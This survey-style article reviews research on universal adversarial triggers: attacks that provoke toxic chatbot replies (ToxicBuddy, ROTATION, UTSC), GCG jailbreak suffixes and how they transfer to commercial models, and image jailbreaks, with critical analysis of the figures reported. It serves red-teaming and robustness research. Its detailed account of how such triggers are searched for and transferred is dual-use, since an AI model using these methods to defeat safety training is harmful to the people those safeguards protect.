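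Mehrabi and colleagues count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher, so the average UTSC-1 message was itself toxic. UTSC-3, the only variant that consistently sent inoffensive messages, was the least successful. When Si and colleagues sent polite messages to a larger DialoGPT, its replies had an average score of 0.075, so UTSC-3 may have drawn little more than the chatbot's usual replies.

UAT-LM shows the same pattern. Its fluency term made the triggers more toxic as well as more fluent, and Mehrabi and colleagues attribute its greater success to the toxicity. It beat plain UAT according to Perspective and Toxic-bert, but not the Safety classifier.

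Their results support the claim that a fluent, relevant message can provoke a toxic reply, but not that such a message is inconspicuous. A chatbot that returns a user's insult has a real fault, but the user might not be surprised by it. Inoffensive messages did sometimes draw toxic replies, however. No UTSC-3 message scored above 0.45, but at least one reply scored 0.64.

### One message for one conversation

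UTSC also loses most of the original triggers' universality. Each message is written for one conversation and would make little sense in another. Only the one-token triggers are reusable. An attacker can't publish a string for others to paste into any chat, because each user would need a dialogue model to write the messages and, for the strongest variant, a classifier to choose between them.

Even the reusable token sometimes contributes little to an attack. Mehrabi and colleagues masked it in the attacker's message as a comparison for their own defence. Toxic replies fell by 75% for UTSC-1 and 50% for UTSC-2, but didn't fall for UTSC-3. In UTSC-3's few successes, the rest of the message was apparently enough to produce a toxic reply. These percentages are rough because they come from small numbers of toxic replies.

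*LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) adds a fluency term to universal triggers for classifiers. Xu and Wang consider it unrealistic to keep a universal trigger related in meaning to every input, so they aim only to make the trigger's own words fit together. A fixed sentence about tomatoes, for example, can't suit a conversation about tax. But some remarks are general enough to suit almost any conversation, and Si and colleagues found some of these.

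### ToxicBuddy's search for polite provocations

Si and colleagues first measured how often ordinary posts draw toxic replies from chatbots. They sent a million posts from /pol/, the politics board of the forum 4chan, to two chatbots. One was a small model from Facebook's open-source BlenderBot family, and the other was TwitterBot, a larger model fine-tuned on Twitter data. Perspective classified each post and reply as toxic or not, again with a threshold of 0.5.

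As in Mehrabi and colleagues' experiment, rude messages were more effective at drawing toxic replies. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 11.3% of toxic posts and 7.3% of non-toxic ones. For TwitterBot the figures were 15.3% and 3.7%. Non-toxic posts with toxic replies still made up a larger share of all exchanges with BlenderBot (5.21%) than exchanges in which both were toxic (3.17%), because the collection contained far more non-toxic posts.

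Many of the successful non-toxic posts were questions, often about race, gender or politics. Others were general enough to fit into a great many conversations. When someone asked the small BlenderBot "What was their conversation about?", it replied that it was about how the user was a bad person.

To build the ToxicBuddy attack, Si and colleagues collected the non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on them, and had it write 3,000 new messages to use as trigger inputs. The attack needs no gradients, and once the model is trained, it doesn't need to contact the target chatbot until it sends the messages.

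After training on TwitterBot's exchanges, ToxicBuddy generated messages that were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply from TwitterBot 23.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the original posts. When it was trained on the small BlenderBot's exchanges instead, its rate against that chatbot was 2.7%, about half that of the original posts.

Training on only the 25 of 100 groups of posts with the most toxic replies raised the success rate on TwitterBot to 37.7%, but made the messages more alike. Si and colleagues suggest that variety matters more to someone testing a chatbot for faults, while an attacker would prefer the higher success rate.

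They then sent the messages built on TwitterBot to three other chatbots. The table gives the share of exchanges in which a non-toxic message led to a toxic reply.

| Messages | BlenderBot, medium | BlenderBot, large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite conversation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Written by people to provoke chatbots | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| ToxicBuddy | 3.3% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| ToxicBuddy, best variant | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.7% |

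ToxicBuddy clearly did better than polite conversation, and that comparison is fair. The comparison with human attackers is unfair because this measure ignores every toxic reply to a toxic message, and many of the human messages were toxic. Replies to the human messages were more toxic on average than replies to the basic version of ToxicBuddy on both BlenderBots (0.152 vs. 0.142 and 0.206 vs. 0.180), and less toxic only on DialoGPT.

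Si and colleagues also tested UAT-LM, attaching its trigger to sentences from Reddit. It succeeded 0% of the time on the medium BlenderBot and 2% on DialoGPT, even though it had white-box access. The same objection applies here, because UAT-LM relies on toxic triggers and the measure excludes toxic messages. The experiment therefore shows only that ToxicBuddy is better at eliciting toxic replies with non-toxic messages.

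Some of the replies were also barely toxic. In one published success, the large BlenderBot called itself a sucker. When three of the researchers labelled messages and replies by hand, they agreed with only 53% of Perspective's toxic labels. A second classifier flagged 3.7% of DialoGPT's exchanges with ToxicBuddy, compared with Perspective's 8.3%. The true success rates may therefore be about half those in the table.

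### Natural triggers for classifiers

Triggers for classifiers don't have to keep a conversation going, so they are a simpler test of whether one fixed phrase can be both fluent and effective. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched only among phrases that a text generator would write. Their generator turns a list of random numbers n into a phrase t, which the program places before each input x. The search repeatedly updates the numbers:

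n ← Π( n + η · ∇ₙ L(F(t; x), y) )

Here F is the classifier, y the correct label and η the step size. Π keeps n within a fixed distance of its starting point, because the generator produces poor text when its input is too unusual. The program converts n into words at every step, which avoids the problem that made He and Glass's continuous search fail.

Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and ranked the results by the classifier's accuracy plus 0.05 times GPT-2's loss per token. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under their eight-word triggers and under ones from Wallace and colleagues' method. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

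| Inputs | No trigger | Natural trigger | Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Sentence pairs, entailment | 89.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentence pairs, neither | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The natural triggers were somewhat less effective than the older ones on film reviews and only slightly less effective on sentence pairs. Crowd workers judged 44% of texts with natural triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text. When workers compared an old and a new trigger on their own, they chose the new one as more natural 78% of the time. This fell to 61% when the triggers were attached to an input, because even a well-formed phrase looks out of place in front of a text about something else.

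A fluent trigger is also more likely to change the correct answer, because readers can dismiss gibberish as noise but will take a readable phrase as part of the text. For film reviews, Song and colleagues avoided this by banning words that express an opinion, as Wallace and colleagues had, so a phrase such as "combined energy efficiency" did not change a review's verdict. For sentence pairs, however, one trigger was about a man drowning, which a reader could easily take as part of the claim.

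The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar conflict in automatic fact-checking. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing", which can reverse a claim's meaning. Adding a term to the objective to favor triggers that preserved the claim's meaning worked, but it made triggers that greatly reduced accuracy harder to find.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) report stronger results for film reviews, with accuracy on positive reviews falling from 91% to 4%. They accepted only three-word triggers that matched common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and penalised high perplexity. But they allowed words that express an opinion, and one of their triggers was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Labelling a review negative when it contains that phrase is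 hardly a mistake. Just adding "bad" three times cut accuracy to 38%.

Their penalty was also too weak to distinguish good English from poor. It subtracts 0.00005 times the perplexity from a classifier loss that ranges from about 0 to 5. Lowering perplexity from 10,000 to 160 raises the resulting score by about 0.5, but lowering it from 160 to 39 raises the score by only 0.006. The grammatical patterns probably did more to make the triggers readable than the penalty did.

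### Ren and colleagues' polite edits

Ren and colleagues' attack, ROTATION, edits a user's latest message so that the chatbot gives a malevolent reply. The edited message must stay close to the original in meaning, be just as fluent, and be no more malevolent. A neural network keeps, replaces or deletes each token, or inserts a new one, and can make several passes over the message. Reinforcement learning trains the network, with penalties for breaking any of the three requirements.

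On DialoGPT, the share of messages that drew a malevolent reply rose from 9.2% to 28.4% in a collection of conversations labelled for malevolence, and from 8.6% to 17.7% in an unlabelled collection from Twitter. These figures count duplicate attack messages once. Human raters found a success rate of 35.6% on the first collection.

The attack met only one of its three requirements on that collection. The edited messages were slightly more fluent than the originals, but their similarity to the originals averaged 0.79 against a target of 1. A classifier's confidence that the edited messages were malevolent rose by 0.29 on average, when it was not supposed to rise at all. In the paper's main example, a user objects to being insulted for having an opinion. The edited message asks why the user always has stupid opinions, and DialoGPT replies with an insult.

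Other versions of the attack added less malevolence and were less successful. The table also includes a comparison in which Ren and colleagues replaced three random words with offensive ones.

| Messages from the labelled collection | Added malevolence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 9.2% |
| ROTATION, trained on as many failed attacks as successful ones | 0.06 | 10.0% |
| ROTATION, without practice on the chatbot | 0.12 | 12.2% |
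| ROTATION, full version | 0.29 | 28.4% |
| Random offensive words | 0.38 | 10.4% |

The least rude version did hardly better than no attack. Random offensive words also achieved almost nothing, so the attacker seems to need an insulting message that makes sense. The Twitter results are more favourable to the attack, since the success rate doubled with only 0.14 of added malevolence.

Repeated attempts also made the attack more successful but less natural. After 18 attempts per message, ROTATION succeeded 94% of the time, but similarity had fallen to 0.62 and added malevolence had risen to 0.55. Inserting random offensive words succeeded 49% of the time after the same number of attempts, so repetition accounts for much of ROTATION's success.

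Ren and colleagues also retrained ToxicBuddy on their data. It succeeded 42.5% of the time, but only 12.5% after they removed duplicates. However, they used greedy decoding for both attacks, while Si and colleagues had sampled ToxicBuddy's messages to keep them varied. The comparison therefore makes ToxicBuddy look more repetitive than it is.

On two newer chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, ROTATION raised the rate of malevolent replies by only 4.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The attack was trained using DialoGPT, not these models, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would resist an attack built for them.

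### Fluency, effect and reuse

The attacks involve different trade-offs. In the table, an attack is reusable if the attacker can use its finished text again unchanged.

| Attack | Fluent | Suits the conversation | Inoffensive | Reusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT-LM | Barely | No | No | Yes |
| UTSC-1 | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| UTSC-3 | Not rated by people | Not rated by people | Yes | No |
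| ToxicBuddy | Mostly | Not tested by Si and colleagues | Mostly, according to a classifier | Yes |
| Song and colleagues' triggers | Partly | Does not apply | Mostly | Yes |
| ROTATION | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

Making a trigger more fluent doesn't always make it less effective. UAT-LM was more fluent than UAT and more successful according to two of three classifiers, and Xu and Wang report that their fluency term made triggers both more natural and more successful. An extra requirement can't improve the best possible score on the original objective, but it may still help because these searches don't reliably find the best trigger, and the trigger that scores best during the search may not work best on new inputs. It is harder to make a trigger both relevant to one conversation and reusable in others, unless it is a general remark.

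Recent work has mostly stopped looking for reusable triggers. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoTox, which starts from a question that might provoke a harmful answer. One language model writes several rephrasings, the chatbot under test answers each, and Perspective scores the answers for toxicity. The rephrasing that produced the most toxic answer becomes the starting point for the next round. The search needs only black-box access, but it must start again for each question and chatbot.

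Corbo and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 671 billion parameters, some of them aligned. Human raters found EvoTox's prompts significantly more fluent than those of existing jailbreak attacks, and psychologists and psychotherapists rated the answers to its prompts as more toxic. However, the basic score depends only on the answer, so it doesn't penalize prompts that are themselves offensive.

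That shortcut may be less useful against aligned chatbots than it was against DialoGPT. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that some deliberately toxic prompts from earlier studies no longer drew harmful replies. They also found that creative writing tasks, which a user might set innocently, could be twice as likely as other tasks to produce toxic text.

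## Whether triggers work on other models

Only some of the attacks described so far worked on other chatbots. The ToxicBuddy messages that Si and colleagues built for TwitterBot also drew toxic replies from DialoGPT. Ren and colleagues' edits worked on DialoGPT but had little effect on Alpaca and Vicuna.

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to build it. Transfer matters most for commercial chatbots, whose parameters are secret. If triggers built on open models also work on these chatbots, keeping the parameters secret gives little protection.

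Researchers use "universal" both for triggers that work on many requests and for triggers that work on many models, but these are separate properties. A convincing test of transfer requires running the trigger on a model that was not used to find it, and comparing the results with that model's behavior without the trigger.

### Early evidence from close relatives

Wallace and colleagues also tested the trigger they had designed to make the smallest GPT-2 produce racist text on a version about three times as large. The larger model's output was explicitly racist 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the smaller one. If each figure is based on 100 samples, the five-point gap could easily be chance, so the trigger may have worked equally well on both. But the two models are similar, since OpenAI trained them on the same text and they split it into the same tokens.

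Transfer between entailment classifiers was just as strong. Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using the averaged gradients of two classifiers, then tested the words on a third. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the best words lowered the third classifier's accuracy by 90 percentage points on average, compared with 89 for the two used in the search. All three were trained on the same dataset of sentence pairs, which is part of the explanation discussed in the next section.

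Results on reading comprehension were more mixed. The source model was BiDAF, a recurrent network, and the targets were QANet, which has a different design, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently. Wallace and colleagues built one set of triggers on a single copy of BiDAF and another on two copies that differed only in their random starting values. Each cell gives the success rate of the triggers built on one copy, then of those built on two.

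| Question type | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3%, 34.4% | 21.9%, 28.9% | 4.2%, 7.3% | 15.4%, 33.5% |
| When | 44.0%, 39.4% | 20.8%, 25.1% | 31.4%, 24.8% | 18.0%, 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7%, 42.9% | 9.4%, 14.4% | 5.9%, 30.7% | 9.4%, 8.4% |
| Why | 31.6%, 31.6% | 14.2%, 14.2% | 49.7%, 49.7% | 20.6%, 20.6% |

For "why" questions, both searches returned the same trigger, which worked better on one of the other models than on the source model. For the other question types, adding a second copy raised the success rate on the other models in seven of nine cases, with an average gain of six percentage points across all nine, but lowered it by 4 to 14 points on the source model. Two large increases account for most of the average gain. Some of the lower success rates may also have little to do with the trigger words,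 because the false answer alone had sometimes fooled the source model.

### Suffixes for commercial chatbots

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to aligned chatbots. Their search method, GCG, looks for a suffix that makes the chatbot begin its reply by agreeing to the request. They averaged the loss over 25 harmful requests and several open models. They built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested all three on 388 new requests.

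The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results are more varied:

| Chatbot | Plain request | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | All three joined into one | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
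| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The figures of 66% and 2.1% come from the last column, where Zou and colleagues tried up to four suffixes on each request (the three short ones and the long one made by joining them) and counted a success if any worked. With PaLM 2, they also drew eight replies per suffix and accepted any harmful one, so each request had up to 32 chances to succeed. The 2.1% applies only to Claude 2. Claude 1, which was actually the smaller Claude Instant, complied with nearly half of the requests.

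The 84% figure does not appear in these results. Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match the table either. All of the figures for GPT-4 are far below 84%.

A single short suffix succeeded on 29% to 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which is strong evidence of transfer. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the plain requests and 5.7% of those that told it to begin with "Sure, here's", but with 47.4% when Zou and colleagues added one suffix they had built entirely on other models. The combined figures, which count a success if any of four suffixes works, don't measure how well one trigger transfers, but they matter for security because a persistent attacker can try four strings as easily as one.

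Adding Guanaco to the search on Vicuna again had uneven effects, making the suffix far more effective against Claude 1 but slightly less effective against GPT-4. In the run with all four models, success on the commercial chatbots rose during the first half of the 500 search steps and then declined, which Zou and colleagues took as a sign that the suffix was fitting the source models too closely.

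Some of the open models tested were too easy to attack for the results to be informative. Pythia-12B complied with nearly every request when it was merely told how to begin its reply, so the suffixes' success rate of nearly 100% on that model is weak evidence that they transfer.

### Meade and colleagues' test on 13 open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) checked how far these results extend. They later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. "Universal" in the original title refers to working across models, and the paper's results show that many triggers do work on new requests.

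They used GCG with the three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had found most effective: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna together with both sizes of Guanaco. For each set they built three 20-token triggers, spending up to 24 hours of computation on each. They drew their 25 requests from a subset chosen for variety, because the original collection was repetitive, with 25 requests containing the word "bomb". They used Llama-Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, to judge the replies.

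Meade and colleagues tested these triggers on the same 25 requests they used in the search. This favours the triggers, which had to generalise to new models but not to new requests.

They reported the mean ΔASR of the three triggers. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 5 of 25 plain requests, an ASR of 20%, and an attacker tries three triggers:

| Input | Harmful replies out of 25 | ASR | ΔASR |
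|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 20% | – |
| Trigger A | 11 | 44% | 24 points |
| Trigger B | 5 | 20% | 0 points |
| Trigger C | 2 | 8% | 0 points, not −12 |

The mean change in attack success rate (ΔASR) is 8 points. Trigger C made the chatbot safer, but its score is set to zero, which keeps it from offsetting trigger A's success in the mean. ΔASR is also a net figure, so trigger B would score zero even if it had turned four refusals into harmful replies and four harmful replies into refusals.

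The mean ΔASR was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β, the newer version of Starling-7B. These models had given no harmful replies to plain requests from the same collection, so gains and losses can't have cancelled out. The triggers apparently drew no harmful replies from them either.

Triggers transferred inconsistently to other models. Those built on two of the three sets of source models had some effect on MPT-7B, and those built only on Vicuna had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The triggers had little effect on OpenChat-3.5. Meade and colleagues consider a ΔASR of about 20 points substantial for transfer, because most triggers scored 50 or less even on the model they were built on.

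### When a trigger fails on its own model

Developers had trained only six of the 13 models for safety by preference optimization: two versions each of Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling. Meade and colleagues therefore built triggers directly on these six, first on each model alone and then on each pair of versions together. None of the nine resulting sets of triggers transferred consistently. Triggers from Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

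Triggers failed to transfer within one family partly because some of them barely worked on the model they were built on. On Llama 2 13B, the three triggers built on that same model had a mean ΔASR of only 4 points, or three extra harmful replies in 75 attempts. One trigger accounted for all three, and the other two drew no harmful replies. A trigger that hardly works on its own model can't be expected to work on another, so its failure on other models is weak evidence about transfer.

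The tests in the opposite direction, from the smaller model to the larger one, are better evidence. In a separate check that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, triggers built on Llama 2 7B worked on that model for an average of 50% of the requests used in the search. So the search could find working triggers for the smaller model, but triggers of this kind didn't work on the larger one.

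Building triggers on more than one model at once didn't solve the problem. Meade and colleagues built three triggers on both sizes of Llama 2, and two of them drew no harmful replies from either model. They concede that some searches had not converged within the 24-hour limit, so a longer search might have done better. They argue that an average attacker would have even less computing power, which is reasonable for an individual but less so for a well-funded organisation.

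### Preference optimization and plain fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues tested whether the method of safety training mattered by comparing two preference-optimized models with five that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on example replies. They fine-tuned three of the five themselves from the base version of Llama 2 7B. The table gives the share of harmful replies to plain requests, averaged over five collections.

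| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful replies without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimization | 0% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimization | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2 | Imitating Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca | General instructions plus 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign | Examples generated by a base model from written guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Imitating a larger aligned model | 12.0% |
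| Koala-7B | Imitating larger aligned models | 20.4% |

DistilLlama2 looked almost as safe as the model it imitated on plain requests, but it was much weaker under attack. Trigger searches on DistilLlama2, Saferpaca, SelfAlign and Vicuna reached high ΔASRs within the first few steps, while searches on Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling were slow and often failed. When triggers were built directly on each model, all five fine-tuned models had higher mean ΔASRs than the two preference-optimized ones.

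Meade and colleagues tested triggers from 21 sets of source models and recorded the best result for each target model. Triggers from other models hardly worked on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling, but they were very effective on several others, including Koala and Saferpaca. A model that has learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests can evidently still be vulnerable to triggers.

Triggers built on fine-tuned models also worked on requests that weren't used in the search. On all four models in the main comparison, ΔASR was higher for 25 new requests from the same collection than for the original 25. The triggers also worked on requests for hate speech and one-sided arguments on controversial topics, though less well on a collection of more conversational questions. All the requests were of similar length, and a long request might weaken the effect.

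DistilLlama2 is the best evidence that the training method matters, because it shares its base model with Llama 2 7B Chat and copies that model's replies. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of training. Meta put far more work into making Llama 2 Chat safe than the researchers put into their three models, and a much larger set of fine-tuning examples might also have made the three models robust.

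Preference optimization for safety doesn't fully predict whether a model resists transferred triggers. OpenChat-3.5 resisted them without it, and GPT-3.5 was vulnerable to them despite having had it.

### Reconciling the two studies

The studies by Zou and colleagues and by Meade and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
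|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Commercial chatbots and open models, few of them hard to break | 13 open models, six of them trained for safety by preference optimization |
| Requests | 388 new ones | The 25 used in the search |
| Judge | Mainly a list of refusal phrases | Llama-Guard |
| Triggers | Best single trigger, or any of four | Mean of three |
| Measure | ASR, with plain requests shown separately | ΔASR |

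Using a list of refusal phrases to detect refusals can badly overstate how often attacks succeed. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, Starling received a request for shoplifting instructions along with a trigger. The reply began with "Sure" but gave advice on avoiding theft. It contains no refusal phrase, so this method would count it as a successful attack. Llama-Guard is probably more accurate, but it checks only whether a reply is harmful, not whether it answers the request.

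The choice of trigger also makes a large difference. When Meade and colleagues repeated one of Zou and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B, using the same kind of judge, their best trigger succeeded on 59.7% of new requests and their three triggers averaged 38.0%, compared with the 84% Zou and colleagues had reported. On Vicuna-7B, the best trigger succeeded on 93.3% and the average was 75.8%, compared with Zou and colleagues' 98%. These tests used the source model, but a study of transfer that reports the best trigger will overstate success in the same way.

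Meade and colleagues used the older judge, the same 388 requests and the same four source models. Their results were similar to those of Zou and colleagues on the four open models they checked, and higher on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They gave these commercial results little weight, because a company can change its system or add filters without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so the companies could have made such changes.

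Meade and colleagues argued that GCG doesn't reliably (in most runs) find triggers that transfer to preference-optimized models, and that the triggers it finds don't transfer consistently (to most other models). They said they weren't ruling out that some triggers transfer. An attacker may need only one good trigger for one commercial service. The two papers are compatible if transfer is possible but unpredictable, and the reproduced results for GPT-3.5 support that reading.

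### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* excludes from its transfer charts every request that the target model answers without a suffix, which avoids the problem of missing baselines. The charts still show GCG suffixes transferring between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 in both directions. Human reviewers agreed with 98.65% of the judge's decisions they checked, so misjudged replies are unlikely to explain much of the effect.

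Whether an attack succeeded depended on the model, the request and the suffix. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others, so an attacker who discards every suffix that fails on its own request may lose useful ones.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. This might mean that searching on a more resistant model produces stronger suffixes, or only that Qwen is easier to attack. Qwen was also the easiest of the study's four models to break with a suffix found for a different request. Separating the two explanations requires comparing suffixes from different source models on the same target.

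*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a defence but includes such a comparison. They built suffixes on three undefended open models, using a newer search designed to improve transfer, and tested them on seven other models. The table gives success rates, and its first row shows how well the suffixes worked on their own source model.

| Target | Built on Qwen 2.5 7B | Built on Llama 3 8B | Built on Vicuna-13B |
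|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 89% | 38% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2 14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

Llama 3 was the hardest source model to break, but its suffixes were the best or joint best on five of the seven targets and close to the best on the other two. This supports the idea that resistant models make better sources, but with only one resistant source, the result could be peculiar to Llama 3. Using a source model from the same family as the target didn't help. Suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked on only 3% of requests to Qwen2, and triggers had also failed to transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2.

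The three commercial chatbots complied with between 1% and 22% of requests, far below the source models' rates. Du and colleagues don't report how often these chatbots complied without a suffix, so the figures are ASRs, and the ΔASRs could be lower. The smallest figures are weak evidence that the suffixes worked, because a few mistakes by the judge or a few borderline requests could produce them. The 20% and 22% for Gemini are stronger evidence, because suffixes from Vicuna reached only 1% on the same chatbot. Gemini's rate of compliance with plain requests is therefore probably very low, unless the Vicuna suffixes made it more cautious.

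Suffixes succeeded against GPT-3.5 much less often than in 2023, when a single suffix built on Vicuna worked about a third of the time. The comparison is loose because the suffixes, requests and judges were different, and OpenAI had since changed the model. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small, inexpensive models from early 2025, and both companies have since released several newer generations. These results are therefore poor evidence about the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

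The newer search's results also weaken Meade and colleagues' contrast between training methods. Developers used preference optimization on both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. In Du and colleagues' tests, the newer search raised the success rate from GCG's 28% to 89% on Qwen 2.5 and from 7% to 38% on Llama 3. Some of the resistance that Meade and colleagues observed may therefore have been specific to one search method.

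### Images that failed to transfer

Many chatbots also accept pictures, so an attacker can put a trigger in an image. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models, which combine a network that processes images with a language model that writes the reply. They looked for single images that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

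Researchers adjusted an image's pixels by gradient descent to raise the probability of helpful replies to harmful requests. This always worked on the model they attacked and took fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had been through safety training. The images also worked on new requests, so they were universal over inputs. But they had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image network or the same language model.

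Text attacks had sometimes transferred better when the search used more models. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images that would work on eight models at once, and did this for three groups of models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and took about as many steps to find as an image for a single model, but none worked on a model outside its group.

The next test used models almost identical to the one attacked. Four models started from the same parameters, and three of them were then trained on extra data. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the replies were. An image built on the fourth model raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the fourth.

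Further training also weakened the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored 87.5% on that model but about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% with no attack. Changing the training procedure from one stage to two stopped transfer completely, even though both models started from identical parameters.

Strong transfer appeared only when Schaeffer and colleagues built an image using eight models that were all very similar to the target. The scores were then close to the maximum, except on the model with two-stage training, which remained resistant. The researchers had no exact definition of "very similar", so this result can't be used to predict which other pairs of models would be vulnerable.

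Like Meade and colleagues, they don't claim that transfer is impossible. They mention that another group claims to have found images that transfer between open models, and they point to differences in how that group tested the images. Their results suggest that an attacker would need several near-copies of the target. Those are easy to get when the target is a lightly fine-tuned public model, but much harder when a company has trained its own model and kept the parameters private.

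## Why universal triggers work

A trigger that works on many inputs must exploit something that doesn't depend on the input. Researchers have looked for it in the training data, the geometry of a model's internal vectors, how the model passes information between tokens, and features that different models share. They studied different kinds of triggers, so several of these explanations could be right.

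### Words that give away the label

Wallace and colleagues traced their entailment triggers to dataset artifacts, accidental patterns in the training data. People who write a sentence to contradict another often use a word such as "nobody", so a classifier can learn to predict "contradiction" from that word without comparing the two sentences.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word w goes with a label l:

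PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 900 sentence pairs, 300 for each of the three labels, and each of three words appears in 30 pairs. If a word were unrelated to the label, about 10 of its 30 pairs would be labeled as contradictions.

| Word | Contradictions among its 30 pairs | Ratio to the expected 10 | PMI with "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 27 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
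| outdoors | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| person | 3 | 0.3 | −1.20 |

Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in the real dataset this way. The trigger words were strongly associated with the labels they pushed the classifiers towards, and "nobody" ranked highest.

They then skipped the search and used the words with the highest PMI for "contradiction" as triggers. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, one classifier's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is more convincing than the one for "no", which is weak evidence because "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

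This experiment shows that a high-PMI word is enough to fool the classifier. To show that the dataset caused the weakness, researchers would have to train another classifier on data without these associations and check whether the triggers stop working.

If triggers work because of flaws in the training data, classifiers with different designs should be vulnerable to the same triggers when they learn from the same data. This is consistent with how well triggers transfer between entailment classifiers.

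Triggers rarely made a classifier switch its answer to "entailment". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers judge entailment partly by how many words the two sentences share, which a fixed trigger can't increase for every pair. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why no trigger reliably switched the answer for contradictory pairs to "neither".

### Where word associations fall short

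Reading-comprehension triggers fit this explanation less well. Wallace and colleagues calculated the PMI between the question type and the words within four positions of each correct answer. The word with the highest PMI before answers to "why" questions was "because", which also appears in the "why" trigger. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never appeared within four words before the answer to a "who" question.

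Wallace and colleagues also built twenty triggers for each question type from random high-PMI words. The best was only slightly more effective than inserting the false answer alone. Word order also mattered, which a count of associated words can't explain. When they shuffled the words around the false answer, the average success rate was low, although the best order came close to the original.

A stronger reason the triggers work is that these models evidently choose an answer largely because it is the right type of phrase, such as a date for a "when" question. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", the triggers succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions, at least twice as often as with full questions.

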